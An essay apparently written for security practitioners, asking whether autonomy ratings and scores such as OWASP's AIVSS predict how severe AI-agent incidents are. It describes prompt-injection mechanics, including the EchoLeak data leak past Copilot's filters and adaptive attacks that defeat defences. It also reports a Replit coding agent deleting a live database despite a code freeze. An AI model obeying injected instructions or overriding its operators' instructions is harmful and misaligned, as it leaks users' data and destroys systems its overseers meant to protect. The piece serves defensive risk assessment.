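# Do multidimensional autonomy ratings for AI agents predict how severe incidents are?

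## What autonomy ratings and severity scales measure

An autonomy rating is a score or level that an organisation gives an AI agent based on its design and deployment, before any incident occurs. Security bodies and researchers have published several rating schemes, which typically cover how far the agent acts without human approval, how many tools it can use, how long it keeps information and how freely it chooses its own steps. Organisations use the ratings to decide which actions need human approval, how closely to monitor the agent and whether to run it at all. Using ratings this way assumes that agents with higher ratings cause worse incidents.

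Two hypothetical agents show why the assumption needs testing. A research agent has forty read-only tools for searching the web, library catalogues, patent registers, weather records and similar sources. It plans its own searches and remembers earlier projects. A database agent has one tool, a command line with administrator's rights over a company's live customer records. It follows a maintenance script written by its developer and keeps no memory of previous runs. The research agent rates much higher on tools, freedom and memory, but the database agent can do more harm, because the company may lose its customer records if it fails, whereas a failure by the research agent results in a poor literature review.

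### Agents and their design dimensions

Researchers have no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions. OpenAI describes agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centres on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) directing their own processes and tool use. Both are compatible with a plainer definition of an AI agent as an AI system that acts through tools to pursue a goal over several steps. A tool is any function the agent can call, from a web search to a command that deletes files.

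Autonomy, for Lassiter and Bent, is an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance. For a rating, the more useful notion is how far the agent acts without a person directing or approving each step, because that depends on the deployment as well as on the system. One company may require a signature for every payment an agent makes while another lets the same agent pay on its own. (Some scales grade autonomy by the role that remains for the user.)

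The schemes rate more than autonomy in this sense. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers on agent security, describes an agent's design along seven dimensions, each with three levels.

| Dimension | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input trust | No external data | External data from predefined sources | External data from anywhere |
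| Access sensitivity | No sensitive data | Predefined sensitive data | Any sensitive data |
| Workflow | Simple chatbot | Fixed steps, set by the developer | Changing steps, set by the model |
| Action | Text responses only | Responses and retrieval | Responses, retrieval and execution |
| Memory | None | Within one session | Across sessions |
| Tool | None | Known tools | Arbitrary tools |
| User interface | Text only | Image previews on the web | Interactive web elements |

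The levels run from least to most flexible, so a high level of "input trust" means that the agent takes in the least trustworthy material. Input trust and access sensitivity together describe an agent's exposure, meaning which inputs can reach it and what it can access. The memory row corresponds to memory persistence, and the workflow row to workflow dynamism, which is how far the model rather than the developer decides the sequence of steps. Kim and colleagues treat the three levels as sample points on a continuous spectrum. They also warn that the dimensions are conceptually independent but can depend on one another in a working system. For instance, an agent that is allowed to pick up arbitrary tools will usually take in outside data through them.

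On this grid, the research agent rates higher on input trust, workflow and memory, while the database agent rates higher on access sensitivity and action. Both are at level 2 in the tool row because each has a fixed set of tools chosen by a developer, and the level is the same whether that set contains forty tools or one. Other rows, mainly action and access, therefore have to capture tool breadth, meaning how many tools an agent can use and how much authority they carry.

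Other schemes that rate an agent's independence can measure different things. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published version 0.8 of its AIVSS scoring system for agents in March 2026. The system has ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The tools factor combines the breadth and authority of an agent's tools in a single number. An agent scores 0 if it has no tools or only read-only ones, 0.5 if it has a tightly limited mix of reading and writing, and 1 if it has broad tools with high authority. The research agent's forty tools are read-only, so it scores 0. The database agent's one tool has great authority but no breadth, so a rater has to decide which of the two counts. OWASP also scores whether an agent can commit actions without a human co-signature. Kim and colleagues leave this out of their seven dimensions and list human involvement among the defences.

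### Severity, likelihood and realised harm

Severity is how bad the harm is when a failure happens, while likelihood is how often failures happen. Suppose one agent fails in one run out of 100 and loses $100 each time, while another fails in one run out of 100,000 and loses $100,000 each time. Both lose an average of $1 per run, but the second agent's failures are a thousand times more severe. A rating might rise with likelihood, severity or both. The design dimensions plausibly differ in which of these they affect, since Kim and colleagues link some of them to the openings an attacker has and others to the damage that follows. A rating that correctly sorted agents by how often they fail would be of little use for predicting which failures would be ruinous.

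Several agent schemes, including AIVSS, build on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an older scale for software flaws. Its core is the base score, a number from 0 to 10 that an analyst derives from a flaw's lasting properties. FIRST, the non-profit association of security teams that owns the scale, sets out the current rules in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023). One group of metrics covers how a flaw can be exploited, including whether an attacker can strike across a network or needs physical access to the machine, what privileges the attack requires, and whether a user has to take part. Another group covers the impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and of systems beyond it. The analyst assumes a reasonable worst case. To turn the metrics into numbers, FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations into 270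 sets, had experts compare the sets, and fitted the resulting order to the scale. Scores up to 3.9 are rated Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical.

The base score therefore does not measure only severity in the sense above. A flaw that attackers can reach over a network scores higher partly because more people could attack it, which bears on likelihood. The score is also not a full account of risk. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which publishes base scores for known flaws, states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." An agent scheme that starts from the base score already mixes severity with some elements of likelihood before it adds anything about agents.

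Counting incidents also requires distinguishing realised harm, which a real party has suffered, from a demonstrated weakness, which is proof that such harm could occur. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *The Agent Incident Registry*, a catalogue of 487 public records. In the summer of 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The registry codes this as realised. That same summer, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on the message. The registry codes this attack, known as EchoLeak, as demonstrated because nobody documented harm to a customer. Records are classified by consequence regardless of motive, so one research demonstration counts as realised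 because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, nonetheless lists EchoLeak with a base score of 9.3, in the Critical band. The score describes what the flaw would have allowed, while the registry entry describes known harm. A study that used base scores to measure "incident severity" would therefore rank EchoLeak among the worst events on record, but a study of losses would leave it out.

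### What it takes to predict

A scale can reflect expert opinion accurately without predicting losses. In *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) asked twelve experts from the group that maintains CVSS to compare 66 common types of flaw. Scores from the version 3 equation differed from the experts' combined judgement by an average of 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. This close fit supports the equation as a summary of what the experts think. The study did not compare the scores with losses, so it does not show whether they predict them.

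A rating can predict an incident's severity only if it was assigned before the incident. The autonomy labels in the Agent Incident Registry don't meet this condition, because Kumar and colleagues base each one on the highest level of independent action that the agent showed during the incident. They label the Replit agent semi-autonomous, for example, because it issued several consequential commands without approval for each. Someone rating the same product on its release day might have chosen a different level, and a test of prediction would have to use that earlier rating.

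A rating also has to be tested on cases in which nothing happened. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, showed why with an early version of CVSS. They took 1,277 flaws that attackers had exploited, according to the security firm Symantec, and tested how well a score of 6 or more picked them out of the national database. Of the exploited flaws, 79% scored 6 or more (the sensitivity), so the score would have seemed a good warning to anyone who looked only at those. But just 44% of the unexploited flaws scored below 6 (the specificity), so more than half of them would have been flagged too. Allodi and Massacci then ran a case-control comparison, in which they matched samples of flaws to the exploited ones on other characteristics. They estimated that fixing flaws based on the score alone would cut risk by about 3%.

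For agents, the equivalent of the harmless flaws is the denominator, the number of deployments or agent runs from which the recorded incidents came. It affects estimates of severity as well as likelihood. If agents with high autonomy ratings also cause thousands of trivial mishaps that nobody reports, the recorded incidents will overstate how severe those agents' incidents typically are.

Finally, a rating has to rank new cases better than an available alternative would. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) give an example of such a test in *Ties at the Top*. They reconstructed the scores of 38,368 software flaws from 2025 as they stood thirty days after publication, then listed the top 5% (1,919 flaws) by CVSS and, separately, by the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next thirty days. Over the following 180 days,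 40 of the 38,368 flaws entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The CVSS list contained 5 of them and the EPSS list 16; a random list of that size would have contained about 2. Among flaws from the first quarter of 2026, 11 entered the catalogue, of which the CVSS list contained 4 and the EPSS list 3, but these counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

That test measured whether flaws were exploited, so the weak result for CVSS in 2025 does not show that it misjudges severity. The test's design carries over to agents, and so does the problem with coarse scales. So many flaws scored 9.8 that a tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, and different choices among the tied flaws could have given CVSS anywhere from 3 to 9 hits. A rating with three or five levels would produce far more ties. The alternative that an agent rating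 has to beat may also be very simple, such as a yes-or-no record of whether the agent can change live data.

### Ordinal scales and confounding

Most of the numbers in these schemes are ordinal, meaning they give an order without equal spacing. Suppose level 1 means a loss of $100, level 2 a loss of $1,000 and level 3 a loss of $1 million. Two incidents at level 2 cost $2,000 in total, while one at level 1 and one at level 3 cost $1,000,100, but the average level is 2 in both cases. OWASP acknowledges this problem in its own scheme by telling assessors not to average scores across findings and to treat 9.4 and 9.7, both Critical, as equivalent. However, its formula adds up ten factors, each of which has three ordered steps.

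Confounding is a separate problem that better numbers do not remove. It occurs when something else varies with the rating and causes the harm. Suppose a firm has twenty agents, each of which has one incident. An incident in the payment system costs $100,000 and one in the staff handbook costs $1,000, whatever the agent's autonomy. The firm has put eight of its ten highly autonomous agents on payments, but only two of its ten closely supervised ones. The average incident then costs $80,200 for the autonomous group and $20,800 for the supervised group. Autonomy appears to make incidents nearly four times as severe, though in this example it has no effect. The remedy is to compare agents that work on the same system, which requires a record of where each agent worked. Kumar and colleagues' registry has a version of this problem, since the more autonomous agents appear disproportionately in the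 kinds of report that tend to involve actual harm.

There are three views of what an autonomy rating can do. The additive view is that every dimension contributes to harm, so a sum across the dimensions ranks agents better than any single dimension does. The gating view is that severe harm comes from particular combinations, such as when an agent takes untrusted input, has access to private data and can send that data out. Such a combination should then decide the rating or the control, whatever the agent scores on the other dimensions. The sceptical view is that a rating describes an agent's design and supervision, which is useful for assigning responsibility, but does not forecast severity.

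## The case for adding the dimensions into one score

The additive view starts from examples such as an agent that pays a company's invoices. If nobody reviews its payments, a mistake continues longer before someone stops it. If it remembers earlier sessions, a false bank detail planted in March can still misdirect money in June. If it hands work to other agents, they may repeat the mistake. Each of these properties can make a loss larger, though a loss can occur without any of them, and adding them up is the simplest way to count them all.

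OWASP's AIVSS is a detailed attempt to add the dimensions into one score. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and it was apparently still the latest version in early December.

### How AIVSS builds its score

AIVSS rates a flaw in a particular agent. The assessor starts from the flaw's CVSS 4.0 base score, then scores the agent on ten factors that OWASP expects to amplify the damage.

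| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in sandboxes or non-critical work | Acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions and retrieval | Natural language drives planning and tool use |
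| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same action | Some variation, strict guardrails | High variation, weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Within one session | Across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on new roles freely while running |
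| Multi-agent | Works alone | Coordinates with one or two known agents | Complex coordination among agents |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own instructions or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

The assessor adds the ten scores without weighting them, which gives a factor sum between 0 and 10. Two formulas then produce the result:

AARS = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

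AIVSS = (base + AARS) × mitigation factor

AARS, the Agentic AI Risk Score, is the number of points the agent's design adds to the base score. The term (10 − base) is the gap between the base score and the maximum of 10, and the factor sum determines how much of that gap is used. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets 0.97 as the default because many attacks on agents consist of ordinary sentences and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. The mitigation factor lowers the total for agents with good safeguards and is otherwise 1.

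In OWASP's tool misuse scenario, one of ten hypothetical examples, an attacker gives malicious instructions to an internet-facing agent, which then uses its code-generation tools to infect the company's internal systems. The base score is 9.4, which is 0.6 below the maximum. The agent scores 0.5 each on persistence and self-modification and 1 on every other factor, and these scores add up to 9. The uplift is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.97, or 0.52, so the final score rounds to 9.9.

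In another scenario, an attacker slowly steers the goal of a long-running online assistant until the assistant gives inaccurate answers. The base score is only 2.1 because the attack is difficult and the damage is limited. OWASP gives the assistant 1 on language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification, 0.5 on autonomy, and 0 on tools, identity and multi-agent work. The factors sum to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or 4.98, and the final score is 7.1. A full point on any factor adds 0.77 points to the final score here but only 0.06 in the tool-misuse scenario.

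OWASP interprets a large uplift as a sign that the agent's design, rather than the flaw, is the main source of risk, so restricting the agent will help more than patching. This is reasonable advice about where to look, but 7.1 seems too high as an estimate of severity. The assistant has no relevant tools, and the harm is inaccurate answers. Persistent memory could make the bad answers last longer, but it is hard to see how opacity or variable behaviour would make them so much more harmful that the flaw moves from Low to High.

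The uplift also compresses the scale. The ten base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, while the final scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven in the Critical band and three in High. Since scores within a band count as equivalent, the method sorts OWASP's own ten examples into just two groups. (It can also place a flaw above another that has a higher base score, which OWASP intends.)

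### From an average to an uplift

In version 0.5, OWASP combined the two parts differently. AARS was simply the factor sum, and the final score was an average:

AIVSS = ((base + AARS) ÷ 2) × threat multiplier

OWASP weighted the technical flaw and the agent around it equally because it considered them equally important and because anyone can check an average. The drawback is that a flaw gets a lower score in a system with few agentic traits, even though it is no less dangerous in ordinary software. For example, a flaw with a base score of 9.4 in a system with no agentic traits gets (9.4 + 0) ÷ 2 × 0.97, or about 4.6, which is Medium. Under the version 0.8 formula, the same flaw keeps its 9.4 because the factors can only add to the base score.

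In one of OWASP's own scenarios, an attacker slips malicious code into an open-source library and takes over the host computer when the agent starts. This flaw scored 5.0 in version 0.5, with a base score of 9.3 and a factor sum of 1. OWASP defended that score by arguing that the agent was merely the victim and its abilities did little to amplify the initial break-in. In version 0.8, the flaw scores 9.7. Most of the increase comes from the new formula, which would give 9.4 even with the old factor sum of 1. The rest comes from OWASP raising the factor sum to 6.5.

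For the assistant with the manipulated goal, the new factor scores matter more. Its score rose from 3.0 to 7.1 between the versions, although the two scenarios are nearly the same. The new formula would have given 5.2 with the old factor sum of 4. The remaining 1.9 points come from changes to the factors, including memory, opacity and self-modification, which each rose from 0 to 1. OWASP also replaced one factor, goal-driven planning, with reliance on natural language.

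These changes make the worked examples weak evidence for the method. In version 0.5, OWASP states that it adjusted the factor scores to align with a ranking of the risks that it had already specified, so the sum's agreement with that ranking does not test the method.

### What OWASP's contributors thought

OWASP offers some separate evidence in version 0.8. In December 2025, it surveyed contributors on the relative severity of its ten categories of risk, but it doesn't report how many responded. Contributors ranked access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and manipulation of an agent's goals. Attacks on the coordination of several agents, tool misuse and memory manipulation came next, followed by supply-chain attacks and impersonation. Untraceable actions and cascading failures ranked lowest.

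This order has little in common with the scores. Goal manipulation is in the contributors' top three, but it has the lowest score of the ten in both versions. Cascading failures rank near the bottom of the survey but score 9.4. If the categories that OWASP groups together are treated as tied, the rank correlation between the survey and the version 0.8 scores is about 0.03, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The survey therefore does not support the scores, though the comparison is rough because each score is for a single scenario, while the contributors judged whole categories. For example, a goal-manipulation scenario in which the agent sent money to the attacker would have scored much higher.

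OWASP interprets the survey differently. The average ratings of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the possible range. OWASP takes this narrow spread as a sign that the risks are closely connected, and argues that this justifies a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", although the ten factors have equal weights. But averages also bunch together when people disagree. If half the respondents rank a risk first and half rank it tenth, its average rank is 5.5, the same as if half ranked it fifth and half sixth. Without the individual answers, a reader can't tell which explanation is right.

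A more basic problem with using the survey to support adding the factors is that contributors compared categories of attack. Their answers do not show whether opacity should count as much as the authority of an agent's tools, or whether either belongs in a severity score. Contributors also gave opinions about severity rather than records of losses.

### How other schemes combine their dimensions

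Other designers have combined similar traits in other ways. The closest to a plain sum is the Agency-Risk Index, which *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses to decide how closely to monitor an agent. It covers autonomy, adaptability and continuity (mainly memory). An assessor scores four criteria for each dimension from 0 to 3. The index averages the criteria within each dimension, then averages the three dimensions and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. Because every dimension has four criteria, this is the same as dividing the total by the maximum of 36. Boundaries at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 separate agents into four tiers, and those in higher tiers get more controls and more frequent monitoring.

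Wang and colleagues justify the equal weights by arguing that the three dimensions create different problems, because autonomy requires limits on what the agent may do, adaptability requires monitoring of its behaviour, and continuity requires oversight of what it stores. They add that a highly autonomous agent that cannot adapt poses different risks from a highly adaptive one without memory. But an agent with full marks on autonomy alone gets the same index, 0.33, as one with full marks on adaptability alone, so the total hides the differences used to justify the weights. The total also leaves out what the agent can damage. The database agent from the previous section, with its single tool and fixed script, would score about 4 out of 36 and fall in the lowest tier even if it never needed approval.

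To evaluate the whole monitoring system, Wang and colleagues had a language model generate 1,033 scenarios in which agents broke rules. The system detected 99.81% of the violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two existing combinations of monitoring tools. The evaluation did not test whether agents with a higher index cause more harm.

A scheme for financial institutions addresses what an agent can damage more directly. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose this score for deciding how strictly to govern an agent:

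R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact, scored from 1 to 10, is the greatest financial or operational harm a wrong output could cause. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. For the tool score, an assessor adds 0.5 for each read-only internal tool, 1 for each read-only external tool, 2.5 for each tool that makes reversible changes and 5 for each that makes irreversible ones, up to 20. The highest possible R is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or above are in Tier 1, the strictest, and those that score below 15.2 are in Tier 3.

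Narayanan and Nagaraj designed the cap to fix a fault in simple sums. One of their 17 example agents is a document indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding the tool weights to the product of impact and autonomy would give it a score of 32, higher than three of the six agents in their middle tier, including one that values collateral. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and falls into Tier 3. Tools can add at most 8 points to R, so an agent can't leave the lowest tier because of its tools alone.

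The multiplication makes the score less useful for predicting severity. An agent with the maximum impact of 10 and four tools for irreversible wire transfers, each of which needs a person's approval, scores 0.6 × 10 × 1 + 0.4 × 20, or 14, and also falls into Tier 3. Approval should make a bad transfer less likely, but it doesn't make a transfer that gets through any smaller. The score is therefore closer to a measure of overall risk than of severity. Where it does reflect severity, much of the information comes from the impact score, an estimate of how bad the harm could be that the head of the business line assigns and the chief risk officer countersigns before the formula is applied.

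Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their wider framework in a simulation of the 17 agents. They made a trade-execution agent fail its safety check and confirmed that the system blocked only the six agents that depended on it directly or indirectly. They also used artificial data to test a method for detecting changes in agents' reasoning. Neither test compared R with actual losses.

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) limit the role of the combined score further in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*. They score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. Some resemble the AIVSS factors, such as autonomy, persistence and control over other agents. Others are much closer to severity, such as the number of people a failure could affect, whether anyone can undo the agent's actions, and how sensitive its data is. They average the scores, but because an average could hide one very high value,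 they rate an agent High if it scores 3 on any dimension or if its user can watch but not intervene.

Under Liu and colleagues' rules, the average never helps to separate Medium from Low, although they say it does. An agent is Low only if every dimension scores 1, and it is Medium if its highest score is 2, whatever the average. The highest score alone determines the rating, so the rating is very coarse. Of the 531,441 possible combinations of scores, one is Low, 4,095 are Medium and the other 99% are High. Real agents are not spread evenly over these combinations, but any agent with long-term memory scores 3 on persistence and is High for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues use an illustrative example to show how the scheme works, but the example does not test it against outcomes.

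### Why a sum may still be the best choice

OWASP's main argument for its factors is that an agent's abilities act as a "force multiplier" for ordinary flaws. Suppose a reporting tool has a flaw, with a base score of 8.0, that lets an attacker send commands to its database. If the tool is passive, the attacker has to find the valuable records and get them out. An agent with the same flaw might find those records and email them to a competitor by itself. OWASP adds that agents can chain several flaws together and carry an attack from one system to another.

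The reasoning is plausible and explains why a rating should look beyond the flaw, but it is less clear that it supports a sum. The harm in this example depends on the agent being able both to read the records and to send them out. In AIVSS, a factor sum of 5 raises a flaw from 8.0 to 9.0, the bottom of the Critical band, whichever factors make up the 5. An agent could reach that sum with full marks on language, context, non-determinism, opacity and persistence, even if its tools were read-only and a person approved every action. A defender of the sum could reply that such agents are unusual, because developers who give an agent memory and let it plan in natural language usually also give it tools and some independence. If the traits tend to occur together, the sum will often be high when the dangerous combination is present, even though it does not measure that combination directly.

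The sum also has practical advantages. Anyone can recalculate an AIVSS score by hand and see which factors raised it. If a developer removes the manipulated assistant's memory, its score drops from 7.1 to 6.3 and its band from High to Medium. A small scoring mistake changes the result only slightly. If an assessor gives one factor 0.5 instead of 1 for a flaw with a base score of 7.0, the result changes by about 0.15 points, whereas one misjudged dimension in ARC can move an agent up a whole tier. And because a sum of ten factors can take 21 values, it produces fewer ties than a three-level rating.

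The best evidence for unweighted sums comes from psychology. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared ways of combining measurements into a prediction. In one of his examples, judges predicted the grades of graduate students from ten pieces of information about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. Adding the ten items with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.60. Weights fitted to past data gave 0.57 when researchers applied them to new students. Equal weights avoid a problem with fitted weights, which partly reflect accidents in the sample, especially a small one. As long as each item counts in the right direction, moderate errors in the weights usually make little difference to the ranking.

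Equal weights could well predict severity better than fitted ones, because there are too few well-documented agent incidents to estimate ten weights reliably. They may also do better than an expert's overall impression, which many organisations would otherwise use. This answers the common complaint that the equal weights in schemes such as AIVSS are arbitrary.

However, Dawes's result holds only if each item is related to the outcome and the person building the sum knows the direction of each relationship. Equal weights remove the need to decide how much each item should count, but that person must still decide which items to include.

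Adding ten weak indicators of severity can produce a fairly good one. When unrelated items are put on a common scale and added, the correlation of their sum with the outcome is the total of the individual correlations divided by the square root of the number of items. If ten unrelated factors each have a correlation of 0.2 with severity, their sum has a correlation of 2 ÷ √10, or 0.63. If only three of the ten are related to severity, the sum's correlation falls to 0.6 ÷ √10, or 0.19. That is slightly worse than using any one of the three alone, and much worse than the 0.35 from adding only those three. Overlap between factors also reduces the benefit. If all ten have a correlation of 0.2 with severity but also a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the sum's correlation with severity is only 0.33.

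Some AIVSS factors probably meet the condition. An agent with more powerful tools can do more damage, and one that acts without approval in production can do more damage before anyone steps in. Non-determinism seems more likely to make failures frequent than severe. Opacity, such as poor logs, might increase the loss from an incident by delaying the response, or it might only make the incident harder to explain afterwards. Settling these questions would require comparing each factor with later losses, and OWASP reports no such comparison.

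## The case for gates on dangerous combinations

The gating view generalises from cases like OWASP's reporting tool, where the leak requires two abilities at once. If serious harm requires several conditions together, a high total score from other traits is irrelevant.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) lists three conditions that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The theft works through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model will read. The model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and a retrieved web page as one sequence of text, and it can't reliably distinguish legitimate instructions from injected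 ones.

Filters that look for hidden instructions help, but Willison considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in security, because attackers can keep rephrasing. A filter that stops 95% of 1,000 attempts lets 50 through, and each does as much damage as it would with no filter. Milad Nasr and thirteen colleagues tested twelve published defences against attackers who adapted to them. Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original tests of most of these defences had found almost no successful attacks. He therefore advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination.

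Counting tools does not reveal the combination, because a single tool can supply all three conditions. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public comments from anyone, open private code and publish changes.

Willison lists fourteen cases of this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outgoing route and leaving the other two conditions in place, which is some evidence that the theft needs all three. But Willison was collecting examples of a pattern, and the list doesn't show how many agents they were drawn from. The claim that data theft needs all three conditions is also close to true by definition, because an outsider can hardly steal private data through an agent that holds none, reads nothing from outsiders or has no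 way to send it. The trifecta is therefore a dependable guide to which agents could leak data. It doesn't show how much they would lose, because an agent with one person's calendar and an agent with a hospital's records can both meet all three conditions.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to other damage that an attacker could make an agent do. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these three properties within a session:

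- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state (for instance, by deleting a file or making a payment) or communicate externally.

Meta's main example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies, and so has all three properties. A developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, keep it in a test environment with no real data, or have a person check each draft unless the recipient is trusted. Meta makes an exception for agents that need all three, which may run under supervision, with human approval "or another reliable means of validation". It also lets an agent change its configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate when it opens internal systems.

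Meta adapted the rule from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers not to combine untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege, because bugs in such code are typically of Critical or High severity. Unlike Meta's explanation, Chromium's distinguishes lowering privilege, which limits the damage, from vetting the input, which makes an attack less likely. Some ways of following Meta's rule therefore don't reduce severity, although Meta states that following it reliably reduces the severity of security risks. If a malicious email gets past the trusted-sender check, the assistant can still read the whole inbox and send mail, so the loss is as large as it would be without the check.

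Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted content and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that any system that matters to the user's security counts as sensitive, so an agent without the second property can change only things that don't matter, as in a sealed test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's definition resolves the objection, but it means that much of the information about severity comes from someone's earlier decision about which systems are sensitive. Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula similarly depends on its impact score.

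Persistent memory is another difficulty because the rule applies to one session at a time. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday with no access to private data and saves a note. On Friday it reads the note while it handles customer records and sends email. Each session appears to comply unless someone keeps track of the note's origin and treats it as untrusted. Memory adds a point or half a point to an additive score, but it matters to a gate because it can supply a condition that the later session would otherwise lack.

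### Why one closed link can be enough

Kim and colleagues provide a structural argument for gates by linking their seven design dimensions to seven risks, which fall into three stages.

| Stage | Dimensions | What greater flexibility makes worse |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Input trust, memory, tool | The number of untrusted routes into the agent |
| Misdirection | Workflow | Obeying the wrong instructions, letting data flow where it shouldn't, acting on the model's own mistakes |
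| Consequence | Access sensitivity, action, user interface | Leaked data, unauthorised changes and corrupted data, drained resources and outages |

Failures pass from one stage to the next. More untrusted routes give an attacker more chances to plant instructions, a model that plans its own steps is easier to redirect, and the agent's access and powers determine what the redirected model can do. If an attack has to pass through every stage, blocking any one stage stops it, however flexible the agent is elsewhere. A summed score does not reflect this effect. AIVSS, for instance, lowers a score by at most a third for safeguards, because OWASP assumes that some risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour will always remain.

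On this account, severity depends mainly on access, action and interface, while the other four dimensions mostly affect how easily something goes wrong. This conflicts with any severity rating that gives memory or workflow the same weight as access. However, Kim and colleagues inferred the mapping from a survey of published attacks and did not test it against losses. The stages also overlap, since memory can leak private data, and a richer interface can open a new channel for attack as well as make the consequences worse.

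The chain can also start with a model's mistake, with no attacker involved, and Kim and colleagues trace a path from such mistakes to corrupted data. Vetting the inputs doesn't block that path, but limiting what the agent can reach and do restricts the damage from both attacks and accidents. This is a good reason to prefer breaking the chain at its last stage.

### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how little autonomy a leak requires. As Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe in *EchoLeak*, Copilot responded to an employee's questions and could read the emails and files the employee could read, but it couldn't send email on its own. An outsider could send the employee an ordinary-looking message with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the message along with internal material and write an answer containing a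 reference to an outside address. The program displaying the answer would automatically contact that address, and the request would carry the internal data out.

Researchers at the security firm Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. In June it published an advisory and said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

An assessor using OWASP's definitions could reasonably have given Copilot 0 for autonomy and 0 for tools, because it took no actions unsupervised and its access was read-only. Yet Microsoft gave CVE-2025-32711, a flaw in Copilot, a base score of 9.3. NVD gave it 7.5, as its analysts did not share Microsoft's view that the flaw could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data. Both scores are high because of what Copilot could read.

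Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, treats the flaw as another instance of the trifecta, and all three conditions were present. But a reviewer who had applied the trifecta to Copilot in advance might well have concluded, reasonably but wrongly, that it could not communicate externally. Copilot had no tool for sending messages, and Microsoft had already added a filter for hidden instructions, a step that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on where images could load from. The attack got past all three protections. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the three conditions are dangerous together, but weaker evidence that an organisation can tell beforehand whether one of them is absent.

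### Decision trees

Security teams already have a method for acting on combinations. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces a numerical score with a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the combination of answers determines the action. The version from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has four possible decisions. For EchoLeak, CISA recorded no known exploitation, an attack that could be automated and total technical impact. Those answers are the same for every organisation, but the priority can still differ between a law firm and a garden centre because the decision also depends on how exploitation would affect the particular organisation.

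OWASP is working with outside partners on an SSVC tree for agents, which it wants people to use alongside the AIVSS score. OWASP reasons that a severity band does not determine what an organisation should do, but a tree can turn the band into a decision that fits the circumstances. A tree also avoids arithmetic on ordinal numbers, because it only needs the categories.

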